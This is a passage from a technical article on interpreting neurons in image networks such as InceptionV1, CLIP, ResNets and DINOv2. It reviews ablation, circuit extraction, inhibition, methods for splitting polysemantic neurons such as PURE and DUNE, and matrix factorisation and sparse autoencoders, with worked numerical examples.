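An ablation can show no effect because another neuron provides the same evidence. Suppose a second neuron, M, also adds 0.8 to the car unit when the photograph shows a car. The total is then 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.5. Removing either N or M leaves 0.7, so the car unit still responds, but removing both leaves −0.1, so it doesn't respond. A researcher who removes only one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that neither N nor M is needed to detect cars. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such redundancy helps explain why studies of single neurons have reached conflicting conclusions about selectivity.

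A neuron's importance partly depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which switched off a random half of that layer's neurons at each training step. Removing any one neuron from that layer after training did much less damage to its worst-affected category, but the worst losses from removing neurons in the layer before became larger. The network had spread information across more neurons in the last convolutional layer while relying more on individual neurons in the layer before it.

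Ablation also gives misleading totals when neurons work together. Without the backup neuron M, removing N lowers the car unit's activation from 0.7 to 0, and so does removing the wheel neuron. If we credit each neuron with the activation lost when it is removed, the total is 1.4, twice the unit's actual activation. We can't measure a separate share for each neuron, because the unit responds only if both are active.

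The result also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose N is active in half of all photographs, so its average activation is 1.0. If we replace N with its average, the car unit still has a total of 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.3 for a car, while the cat unit has a total of −0.1 for a cat. N now seems essential for cats but only helpful for cars, whereas setting it to zero makes it seem essential for both. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing growing numbers of neurons with their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

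*Selectivity considered harmful* points out that removing a neuron shows whether a trained network depends on it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. Even a perfect ablation would have this limitation.

### Following a neuron's output through CLIP

Most of this evidence comes from older convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Attention heads move information between patches, and layers of neurons process each patch separately. Both add their results to the patch's list, so every neuron contributes to a running total. The network produces its final output from one extra list, called the class token.

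Backup is a serious problem in these models. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a version of CLIP with a vision transformer of 12 layers. A neuron there has almost no direct effect on the final output, and ablating it reveals little because other parts of the network make up for its absence. They therefore calculated the part of its effect that passes through later attention heads and then straight to the output. They call this the second-order effect. For an image I, it is

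φ(I) = Σ (activation × attention weight) × (fixed vector)

The sum runs over all patches and all later attention heads. The attention weight is how strongly the head weights that patch when it updates the class token. The fixed vector depends only on the network's weights and is the direction in which that head moves the output when the neuron is active.

When the activity of every neuron in layer 9 was replaced with its average at once, as in ordinary ablation, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. Removing only the neurons' second-order effects gave a lower accuracy, 29.6%, because this calculation subtracts the effects from the output without letting the rest of the network respond. Any repair during the ordinary ablation must have come from later layers, since all of layer 9 was ablated.

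Gandelsman and colleagues found that a neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. When they removed each neuron's effect everywhere except on the images where it was largest, accuracy hardly changed. Removing it for just the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly. Averaging a neuron's effect over all images would therefore miss most of what the neuron does.

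They also found that each neuron's second-order effect can be approximated by one direction in the output, with little loss of accuracy. The neuron moves the output more for some images than for others, but in roughly the same direction each time. This resembles N, which always adds to the car and cat units in the proportion 0.8 to 1.0. In layer 9, though, a single direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variation in the effects. The calculation also leaves out any effect the neuron has through later neurons.

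CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of words or phrases. For one neuron, the main phrases described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, while the main single words included "yacht" and "motorhome". The researchers conclude that the neurons are polysemantic. These lists are weak evidence on their own, because each neuron's description used up to 128 phrases, and a sum of that many phrases can probably also approximate a direction with one unfamiliar meaning.

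A further experiment supports the claim. If the same neuron moves the output towards both ships and cars, adding suitable objects to a picture of one should make CLIP more likely to mistake it for the other. Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures on this principle and report that they fooled CLIP at a significant rate. This shows that the concepts share an effect, and that other neurons don't always correct for it. The neuron may still be responding to a single feature that ships and cars share, such as a large smooth body.

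### Extracting the circuit behind a neuron

Researchers extract circuits to find out which other neurons a neuron works with, because measuring its effect on the output doesn't show this. Olah and colleagues traced the car circuit by hand, looking for large weights between neurons with recognisable responses, but newer methods trace circuits automatically.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, start from one target neuron and remove as many of the connections leading to it as they can without changing its activations much. Their unit of connection is a kernel, the small grid of weights that links one channel to another in the next layer. There are far too many combinations of kernels to test, so they give each kernel a score:

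score = average of |a × ∂f/∂a| over all positions

Here a is what the kernel adds at one position, and ∂f/∂a is how fast the target's activation, f, rises as a rises. If a kernel adds 2 at some position and each extra unit there would raise the target by 0.3, that position contributes 0.6 to the kernel's score. The method adds up each kernel's scores over many images, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and sets the rest to zero. The network isn't retrained afterwards, since it might then learn a new way to compute the target.

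The number of kernels a neuron needs varies widely. In an AlexNet trained to use few connections, the activations of all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers had a correlation above 0.99 with their original values when half of the relevant kernels remained. Some neurons behaved nearly as before with 0.1% of them. For neuron 56 in the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. These 13 kernels suggest that the neuron mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although its feature visualisation looks complicated.

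### How far do circuits overlap?

The same method can also extract a circuit for a chosen subset of the images that excite a neuron. Hamblin and colleagues saw this as a way to test the rival explanations of polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to cats and cars because they share a feature, the same circuit should produce both responses. If the neuron mixes unrelated features, it should be possible to find a circuit that preserves its response to cats but not to cars.

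One test used neuron 9 in the last convolutional layer of the sparse AlexNet. This neuron responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The circuit for terriers kept its response to terriers after losing much of its response to metal, and the circuit for metal did the reverse. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where neurons respond to things such as edges, but shared fewer in later layers. The first-layer neurons therefore take part in both computations, like the edge detector with many uses.

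As a control, they split the images at random, so both halves contained terriers and metal. The circuits for the two halves overlapped heavily in every layer, and each kept its response to the other half's images. Noise in choosing the kernels therefore can't explain why the terrier and metal circuits differed.

This still doesn't prove that the neuron mixes unrelated features, as another of their experiments shows. For a neuron that responds to concentric circles, they extracted one circuit for each of two arcs from different parts of a circle. Each circuit kept its response to arcs of any size at the same angle, but lost its response to arcs at other angles. The two circuits' kernels had an intersection over union below 0.1 in every layer. For two circuits with 100 kernels each, that means sharing fewer than 19.

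A circle detector's circuits barely overlap, even though most people would say it has one meaning. A detector for Vs could be similar, with one circuit for a V made of fur and another for a V made of metal. Separate circuits can therefore show that a network computes two responses in different ways, but not that the responses are unrelated. The random split doesn't help settle this because both halves contain the same mixture of images. A better control would be to take neurons that people agree are monosemantic, divide their images by a visible difference such as colour, and measure how much the circuits overlap.

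Hamblin and colleagues chose their terrier neuron because the images that activated it most strongly fell into clusters, and they used a network trained to be sparse, so the degree of separation they found may not be typical of an ordinary network.

### Neurons that several outputs share

Those circuits lead into a neuron, but to show that it has several roles, researchers need circuits that use its output. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) score each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the later one. They average the scores over images of a concept and keep a fixed number of neurons per layer. They then go back and forth through the layers, swapping neurons for others with stronger links to the rest of the circuit, until the selection stops changing. With 100 photographs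 of cars and five neurons per layer, this method recovered the whole car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found in InceptionV1, along with other neurons that respond to cars.

To test whether circuits share neurons, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish, in which each image combines objects from two of ten categories. One class shows a tabby cat with pyjamas, and another shows a tabby cat with a joystick. They retrained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such combinations. They then extracted circuits from the last three layers, one for each object and one for each combination.

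The circuits for "tabby and pyjamas" and "tabby and joystick" shared neurons that also belonged to the circuit for tabby cats alone. To test whether such shared neurons matter, Rajaram and colleagues blocked the flow of information between the first two layers of an object's circuit. When they blocked the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognised the loafer but no longer the car, and became about equally likely to choose any class with a loafer.

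This is clear evidence that several outputs can depend on the same group of neurons. But the dataset favors this arrangement, because the network can learn "tabby" once and use it for every class that contains a tabby. Ordinary photographs don't have such a neat set of shared parts, so the amount of sharing in CatFish is weak evidence of the amount elsewhere.

Rajaram and colleagues also compared their circuits with the neurons that had the highest activations for each object. The two sets differed considerably, and blocking the most active neurons impaired classification much less than blocking the circuits. Some neurons are therefore highly active for an object but contribute little to its classification. Blocking neurons chosen for their large weights had almost no effect.

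Two circuits in the same network can also be largely separate. CLIP may label an apple an iPod if someone sticks a note saying "iPod" on it, and it makes the same kind of mistake with traffic lights that have the wrong colour written on them. Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit for the text and removed it, which raised accuracy on the misleading traffic lights from 3% to 87%, so recognising the lights' colour can't have depended heavily on the neurons they removed. The researchers tried several layers and circuit sizes, so accuracy might be somewhat lower on new images.

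In more recent work, Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, look for circuits that compute whole categories, while *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for finer-grained circuits that represent individual concepts. Estimates of overlap between circuits depend partly on which images researchers choose and how many neurons or kernels they keep, because both choices affect which circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem of how stable extracted circuits are.

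### Inhibition is harder to see

In some of its roles, a neuron may prevent a later neuron from responding. These roles are easy to miss because they matter only when the later neuron's other inputs would make it respond.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) look for images that strongly excite and inhibit a target neuron at once. They multiply the activation of each neuron in an earlier layer by its influence on the target, then add up the positive and negative results separately. Suppose these sums are +6 and −6 for one image and 0 and 0 for another. If we ignore the bias, the target's total is 0 for both, but only the first image shows inhibition. Without the negative weights, the target would respond to that image by mistake.

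This calculation treats the target's total as a sum of contributions, which is an approximation. Hamblin and colleagues checked it on the category scores of several networks. The summed contributions correlated almost perfectly with the true score when measured from most layers, but not when measured from the pixels.

They used the method on 3b:379, a curve detector in InceptionV1. Curves in one orientation excite it, and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. In some of the tense images, the two curves are in different places, so each one's contribution is easy to see. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place through different channels. A heatmap highlights the same spot for both, so the researchers had to make separate images that exaggerate what excites the neuron and what inhibits it.

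Inhibition sometimes only cancels interference between features in superposition, rather than helping to distinguish similar things. Hamblin and colleagues showed this by repeating Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment with six features. With 12 hidden neurons, two per feature, each feature affected only its own output. With ten or fewer, a feature could both excite and inhibit unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled out. These cases look just like tense images, but they aren't evidence of what the affected output detects.

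They then looked for signs of the same thing in InceptionV1. For 20 random neurons in each layer, they collected the images with the largest total of excitation and inhibition. In deeper layers, many neurons shared these images, even though the images that activated them most strongly were almost all different. This would be expected under superposition, since one feature would disturb many neurons. The overlap isn't conclusive evidence, because a crowded photograph that activates much of the earlier layer could also produce large positive and negative contributions everywhere.

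A negative weight in a deep layer may mean that one feature counts as evidence against another, or it may only remove interference between features that share neurons. Hamblin and colleagues expect that researchers will have to separate those features to tell which is the case.

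## Can a polysemantic neuron be split into single-function parts?

If a neuron responds to terriers through one circuit and to metal cylinders through another, researchers can try to split it into separate neurons, one for each circuit. Several methods do this by collecting inputs that activate the neuron, sorting them by which neurons in the layer below caused the activation, and treating each group as a separate part of the neuron. Some methods only sort the inputs, while others also rewrite the neuron's weights so that each part computes its own value.

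### Contributions from the layer below

Suppose a neuron, P, responds to cats and cars. It takes input from four neurons in the layer below. The weights are +1 for fur, metal and edges and −1 for round outlines, and P's bias is 0. Each input contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. The table shows these contributions for three photographs.

| Photograph | Fur | Metal | Edges | Round outline | Total |
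|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Curled-up cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

P's activation is 3 for both the cat and the car, so we can't tell from it which one the photograph shows. We can tell from the contributions, because the cat's list and the car's list have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 (1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common).

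*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) calls such a list of contributions a neuron embedding. Most of its results concern GPT-2 small, a language model. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 passages that produced at least 75% of its highest known activation, then merged similar passages into clusters until the clusters were more than 0.5 apart (distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity). P's cat and car are 0.87 apart, so they would stay separate. One neuron's passages formed six clusters. Another neuron had a main behaviour and a rare one. Examples of the main behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading a page of top examples would probably have missed the rare one.

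Multiplying each input by its weight removes information that the neuron ignores. If the layer below also had a neuron for blue sky and P's weight on it were 0, two photographs of cats, only one of them showing blue sky, could produce very different activations in that layer but identical contributions to P. In GPT-2 small, using contributions instead of the raw inputs reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Each cluster may still have more than one meaning.

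Foote's one experiment on images used a small classifier of handwritten digits and a sparse autoencoder trained on its hidden layer. During training, Foote penalised the autoencoder whenever a unit received a pattern of contributions unlike its usual one. The typical distance between a unit's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, as expected when that distance is penalised. But the units also became active for more images, and Foote suspects that they had come to represent broader features. When the classifier had to use the autoencoder's reconstruction, its accuracy fell by 4.6 points with the penalty and 1.5 points without it.

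### PURE

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, sort photographs in a similar way. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. For each photograph, multiply the activation of every neuron in the layer below by the rate at which the target neuron's activation rises with it.
3. Sort the resulting lists into a chosen number of clusters, usually two, and average the lists in each cluster.
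4. Treat each cluster as a circuit with its own "virtual neuron". For a new photograph, calculate its list and assign it to the cluster with the nearest average.

For P, the rate in the second step is the weight as long as P is active, so PURE would use the contributions in the table above. The more general calculation also works when there are several operations between the two layers.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, which are convolutional networks, with 34, 50 and 101 layers. One neuron responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. The method separated each pair. Of five neurons picked at random from the 50-layer network, two seemed monosemantic, two separated well into two groups, and one seemed to have three meanings, so two groups weren't enough.

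The main comparison is with an earlier method from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023). It also starts from the images that activate one neuron, but clusters them by the activations of that neuron's whole layer. Each cluster yields a concept vector, which is a direction in that layer. A concept vector can draw on any neuron in the layer, so it isn't strictly a part of the original neuron.

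The activations of a whole layer reflect everything in a photograph. One ResNet neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top photographs also contain boats or aeroplanes, which have little to do with its response. Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering by activations exaggerates the differences between such photographs. PURE is largely unaffected by these objects.

The PURE paper compared the methods by cropping each photograph to the region that mattered to the neuron and measuring the similarity of the crops with CLIP. Crops were more similar within PURE's groups, and less similar between them, than in the groups based on activations. This held for all three ResNets and for two to five clusters. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

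PURE's clusters can still reflect the mix of photographs more than the neuron's different responses. If many of a neuron's top photographs come from one ImageNet category, such as lacewings, they may resemble each other so closely that they form one cluster and everything else falls into the other.

### Splitting the weights

PURE's virtual neurons are groups of photographs, so researchers can't ablate one or run feature visualisation on it in the usual way. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) therefore build new channels with their own weights.

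The method starts with a channel that contributes substantially to the scores of two ImageNet categories. For each category, it averages the contributions the channel receives from the layer below. If the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5, the method classes the channel as polysemantic and replaces it with three channels in a new layer. The first leaves out the inputs that matter mainly for the second category, and the second leaves out those that matter mainly for the first. Both keep all the shared inputs, so adding the two channels would count those inputs twice. To correct this, the method subtracts a third channel that contains only the shared inputs. For P's photograph of a cat, the cat channel gives 2 + 1 = 3, the car channel gives 1 for the edges, and the third channel also gives 1. The result is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the same as before the split.

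The main example is a ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. On photographs not used to make the split, one new channel responded to clocks much as the original did and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. Feature visualisation also showed the two separately, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image.

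Across all channels in that layer that met their definition, the new channel for the category shown averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation. The other new channel averaged −9% or −21%, and the third was close to 0. Hesse and colleagues separate the categories cleanly, but they need category labels to do it. They split a channel between two categories at a time, and expect the method to work better in later layers, where channels correspond more closely to categories.

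*DUNE* ("disentangling units with no error"; Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It clusters a neuron's contributions much as PURE does, but first scales each list of contributions to unit length so that only the pattern matters. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups and leaves out scattered points. DUNE then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the groups.

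Suppose the program finds one cluster of cats and one of cars in P's inputs. The cats have the scaled contributions (0.89, 0, 0.45, 0) and the cars (0, 0.90, 0.30, −0.30), in the order fur, metal, edges and round outlines. An input belongs to one part alone if its contribution there is clearly the larger, ignoring signs. The test multiplies the larger contribution by a margin between 0 and 1 and checks whether it still exceeds the smaller one. With a margin of 0.5:

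- Fur goes to the cat part, because 0.5 × 0.89 is more than 0.
- Metal and round outlines go to the car part for the same reason.
- The two parts share edges, because 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.22 is less than 0.30. Each part gets half of the weight.

The cat part's weights are therefore (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and the car part's are (0, 1, 0.5, −1). These add up to P's original weights, (1, 1, 1, −1), so for any input the two parts' totals add up to P's original total. If P had a bias, DUNE would divide that too. DUNE chooses a margin for each neuron by trying 20 values and keeping the one that makes each part respond most distinctly to its own cluster.

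### The problem with the ReLU

The parts add up to neuron P's total before the ReLU. If each part were a separate neuron with its own ReLU, their outputs might not add up to P's output.

| Photograph | Cat part | Car part | Sum, then ReLU | ReLU on each part, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Car | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Curled-up cat | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

For the curled-up cat, the round outline should lower P's activation from 2 to 1. But the outline's negative weight now belongs to the car part, whose own ReLU would turn −1 into 0, so the inhibition would be lost. With two parts, this error occurs only when one is positive and the other negative before ReLU, and it equals the smaller of their absolute values.

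Each method avoids the problem differently. Foote's neuron embeddings and PURE only sort inputs, so they don't divide the neuron's activation. A disadvantage is that PURE must assign the whole activation to one virtual neuron. Suppose an image shows a cat asleep on a car, and the contributions are 2 for fur, 3 for metal, 1 for edges and −1 for round outlines. These contributions are closer to the car average, so PURE would assign all 5 units of activation to the car neuron, including the 2 from fur. Concept vectors start from activations after the ReLU and leave the neuron unchanged.

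Hesse and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues sum the parts before applying any ReLU. Hesse and colleagues' new channels have negative averages, which would be impossible if each channel had its own ReLU. The placement of the ReLU isn't an issue in DUNE's main tests, because the method splits the outputs of a layer with no activation function after it. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are often active and sometimes negative, which can make them harder to interpret.

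This keeps the network's output exact, but the effect of one part can now depend on the other. If the car part is −3 for some photograph and the cat part is 2, P outputs 0, and the cat part has no effect even though it detected a cat. The label "car" also doesn't explain why the car part inhibits P when the photograph shows a curled-up cat. Labeling each part therefore doesn't fully explain the neuron.

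### How well do DUNE's parts work?

Bağcı and colleagues' main test used DINOv2 and ImageNet photographs. For each of the 768 outputs of the model's last layer of neurons, they clustered the 400,000 image patches with the highest activations, out of roughly 2.5 million. This split each output into eight parts on average. PURE's selection of 100 photographs is much narrower, so DUNE is more likely to find meanings that appear only at moderate activations.

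| Measure | Original units | DUNE's parts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a unit's 100 top images (maximum 100) | 36.2 | 64.9 |
| Correlation between real activations and those predicted from one concept | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Comparisons of top images won in the eyes of AI judges | 42.8% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy of the network on ImageNet | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The judges were three AI models, which chose the more coherent of two nine-image grids. Accuracy stays the same because the parts add up to the original outputs. Most other methods that Bağcı and colleagues tested, including most sparse autoencoders, only approximate those outputs and reduced accuracy by up to 7 points.

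To test whether any small piece of a neuron looks cleaner than the whole, Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random into the same number of parts. The similarity score was 35.7, no better than for the original units, so the pattern of contributions matters.

The correlation of 0.34 is a large improvement, but a single concept still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical part's activation (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Some of the shortfall may come from the model that estimates how strongly the concept is present in each image. Even so, the typical part is far from monosemantic in the strict sense. Top images can be misleading here too. A variant of the method raised the similarity score to 80, but its correlation was only 0.26.

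The benefit also varies between networks. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, DUNE raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.43. In ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network tested, the correlation hardly changed (from 0.182 to 0.185), although the top images became more alike. The ConvNeXt V2 result is relevant to InceptionV1, which is also convolutional. DUNE currently handles only fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it couldn't split InceptionV1's 3×3 and 5×5 filters without an extension.

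Testing on DINOv2's outputs may also make the method look better than it is. In a standard vision transformer, these outputs are added to the running total without an activation function on each one, so they lack the privileged basis that a ReLU creates. This makes it less surprising that the original units were mixed, and the results are weak evidence of how mixed the neurons inside the layer are.

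In at least one small language model, Gemma 3 270M, a neuron's parts are easier to interpret at their strongest activations than over their full range. Bağcı and colleagues had an AI judge pick out the one passage in five that didn't activate a part. It was right 20.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Its accuracy rose to 38.3% when a passage counted as activating only if it brought the part to at least 75% of its maximum activation.

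### How many parts does a neuron have?

In each of these methods, the number of parts depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The clustering steps in PURE and in Nguyen and colleagues' method return as many groups as the researcher specifies. In Foote's method, the number depends on the distance at which merging stops, which was set at 0.5. Hesse and colleagues would not have counted their clock-and-cauliflower channel, which had a similarity of 0.47, as polysemantic if they had set the limit at 0.45.

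HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters from the data, but its settings also affect that number. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted them so that DUNE would produce about as many units as the sparse autoencoders they compared it with. When they clustered only the top 60,000 patches, DINOv2's outputs split into an average of 4 parts each. With 400,000 patches the average was 8, and allowing slightly smaller clusters raised it to 11.

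The parts add up to the original unit in all three cases, so we can't use an exact sum to decide which number is right. Even the random split's parts added up exactly. The exact sum is useful because it guarantees that the split hasn't changed the network, but it isn't evidence that the parts are real.

More parts may also reflect finer distinctions within one concept. Gupta and Kumar's index has the same problem. Splitting a neuron that responds to dogs into one part for faces and another for legs would make each part's top images more alike and improve most of the scores.

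### A neuron for one shape would also split

Suppose P's first input now detects the point of a furry chin and its second detects the point of a metal bonnet, while the third and fourth still detect edges and round outlines. P then responds to a V, whether it is made of fur or metal, and round shapes inhibit it. The numbers in the tables stay the same, so every method that sorts contributions would still split P into a part for cats and a part for cars.

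A successful split therefore doesn't show that a neuron's responses are unrelated, and neither do the separate circuits in Hamblin and colleagues' circle detector. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless define a polysemantic channel as one whose two categories rely on different inputs. By that definition, a neuron that combines two kinds of V is polysemantic, however simple its response.

The outcome depends on where in the network the two kinds of V are combined. If the layer below already has a neuron for Vs of any material, a cat and a car will produce similar contributions and stay in one cluster. If P is the first neuron to combine furry Vs with metal ones, cats and cars will form two clusters. PURE could therefore help test the V-shape reading of 4e:55, but mostly by supporting it. A single cluster of cat faces and car fronts would be some evidence for a shared feature, provided that the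 neurons below aren't themselves mixtures of cats and cars. Two clusters would be compatible with both readings.

Dreyer and colleagues found a similar case in the 50-layer ResNet. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs in one group and the windmills in another. The contributions from the layer below can be similar for images like these, which would suggest that the network treats them as much the same thing. But the main comparison also used CLIP to score the methods, so a method that correctly kept the triangles together would score worse than one that separated dogs from windmills.

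DUNE's tests use several measures, but they don't remove this problem. One score measures similarity using DINOv2's representation, others use models trained on images and text, and the AI judges look for a nameable theme. The judges' instructions allow shape as a theme, but nine dogs are easier to recognise as a coherent set than four dogs and five windmills. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and recommend testing in controlled settings, where the right answer is known in advance. For example, researchers could train a network in which some neurons detect one shape in two materials and others combine two unrelated features, and a good method should split only the second kind.

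### Separate inputs, shared output

These methods divide a neuron according to what activates it but leave its outgoing weights unchanged, so later neurons still receive only the total. An activation of 3 in P has the same effect on the next layer whether most of it came from the cat part or the car part. The network can't use one part without the other, so the parts can have single functions only in the sense of having simpler responses.

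Splitting also doesn't help with a clean multi-role neuron such as an edge detector. The neuron might receive the same pattern of contributions from every edge, in which case DUNE would find one cluster and not split it.

Researchers can still test more directly whether the division is useful by using the parts separately. Bağcı and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that describes images. To remove a cake from a caption, they asked the model whether the picture contained a cake, identified the parts that favoured "yes", and set them to 0. They repeated this for 2,955 image-object pairs, covering 37 kinds of object.

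| Units set to 0 | Captions that no longer mention the target | Other objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| All original neurons that favoured "yes" | 18.9% | 77.7% |
| All DUNE parts that favoured "yes" | 69.1% | 56.3% |

Intervening on the parts removed the target far more often than intervening on the neurons, but it also disrupted the rest of the caption more. Bağcı and colleagues multiply the two percentages, which gives 0.15 for the neurons and 0.39 for the parts. With stronger interventions, the neurons reached 0.23 and the best sparse autoencoder 0.32. The parts therefore gave the best balance, but intervening on them still removed almost half of the other objects. If each part had only one function, removing the cake should have left the table and the plates in the caption.

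DUNE also splits each neuron separately, so several neurons may each end up with a part for dogs. The 768 outputs of DINOv2 yielded about 6,000 parts, but many of these could represent the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing highly correlated parts, although the remaining parts would no longer add up exactly to the original outputs. Representing each shared concept only once requires a method that decomposes the whole layer together.

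## What becomes of a neuron when a layer is decomposed into shared factors?

Methods that decompose a whole layer look for patterns of activity that recur across images and describe each image as a mixture of them. They start from a table of activations, A, with one row per image (or per position in an image) and one column per neuron, and rewrite it as a product of two other tables:

A ≈ U·V

Each row of V is a factor and lists how strongly every neuron takes part in one pattern. Each row of U gives the amount of every factor in one image. A neuron's column in V lists its roles, and it has as many roles as the column has non-zero entries.

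### One set of activations, several lists of roles

Consider a layer of three neurons and two photographs of a cat on a car. The activations are (2, 5, 3) for one photograph and (1, 2, 1) for the other. A fur factor (1, 1, 0) and a metal factor (0, 1, 1) fit both exactly:

2×(1, 1, 0) + 3×(0, 1, 1) = (2, 5, 3)

1×(1, 1, 0) + 1×(0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 1)

Neuron 1 has a role only in the fur factor, neuron 3 only in the metal factor, and neuron 2 in both. But other pairs of factors fit the same activations just as exactly.

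| Factors | Amounts in (2, 5, 3) | Amounts in (1, 2, 1) | Roles of neurons 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 and 1 |
| (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2) | 1/3 and 4/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2, 2 and 2 |
| (2, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 2, 2 and 2 |

The network is the same in every row, yet neuron 1 has one role in the first row and two in the others. There are infinitely many such pairs, because we can mix the factors in V with any invertible table R and undo the mixing in U:

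U·V = (U·R⁻¹)·(R·V)

A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that a neuron has the roles listed in its column. The names "fur" and "metal" don't help establish those roles either, since both photographs contain fur and metal.

More varied photographs can help make the factors unique. Suppose we add a cat on a lawn, with activations (4, 4, 0), and an empty car, with (0, 3, 3), and require every entry in U and V to be zero or positive. A factor that contributes to the cat on the lawn can't involve neuron 3, because no other factor could cancel its effect there. For the same reason, a factor that contributes to the empty car can't involve neuron 1. The only two factors that now fit all four photographs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), apart from their scale. They are unique because fur and metal each appear without the other in some photographs. If every cat in the training photographs sat on a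 car, the factors would not be unique, however many photographs we used.

Counting roles also requires a cut-off, since few entries in a fitted table are exactly zero. A neuron whose column contains 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 has one role with a cut-off of 0.5, two with a cut-off of 0.1, and four with no cut-off.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

The requirement that nothing be negative defines one of the oldest methods, non-negative matrix factorisation. It minimises

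‖A − U·V‖², with every entry of U and V at least 0

for a number of factors that the researcher chooses. It suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. It also makes factors easier to read, because each one can only add to an image's description.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) factorises InceptionV1's activations for a single photograph to sort the neurons into a few groups. Each position in the photograph is a row of the activation matrix A. *CRAFT* (2023) factorises the activations for many crops of photographs from one category. In both cases the factors depend on the chosen images. *Visualizing Weights* factorises the connections between layers, so a factor groups neurons with similar weights instead of neurons that are active together.

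These factorisations usually have far fewer factors than the layer has neurons, which makes them useful as summaries but unsuitable for finding features in superposition. In the pentagon example of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions, so listing them all takes five factors. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that standard factorisations can't produce that many, because they find at most as many components as the smaller side of the table they factorise.

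### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have many more factors than neurons. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a factor, b is a constant list of activations, and each f is the amount of a factor in this input. An encoder computes the amounts from x with one layer of weights and usually a ReLU. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

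The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the sum of the factors' amounts, each multiplied by the factor's length so that making f small and d long doesn't lower the penalty. A larger λ leads to fewer active factors and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

The penalty applies to the rows of U, which show how many factors each image needs, while a neuron's roles are in the columns of V. A decomposition can therefore become sparser while giving each neuron more roles, as with the two photographs of cats on cars. Both original factors have length √2 ≈ 1.41, so their total penalty is (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)×1.41 = 9.90, before multiplying by λ. For the factors (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), it is 8.73. The penalty is lowest, at 8.61, when each photograph's own activations are its factor. Every photograph then needs only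 one factor, but every neuron has two roles and the factors explain nothing.

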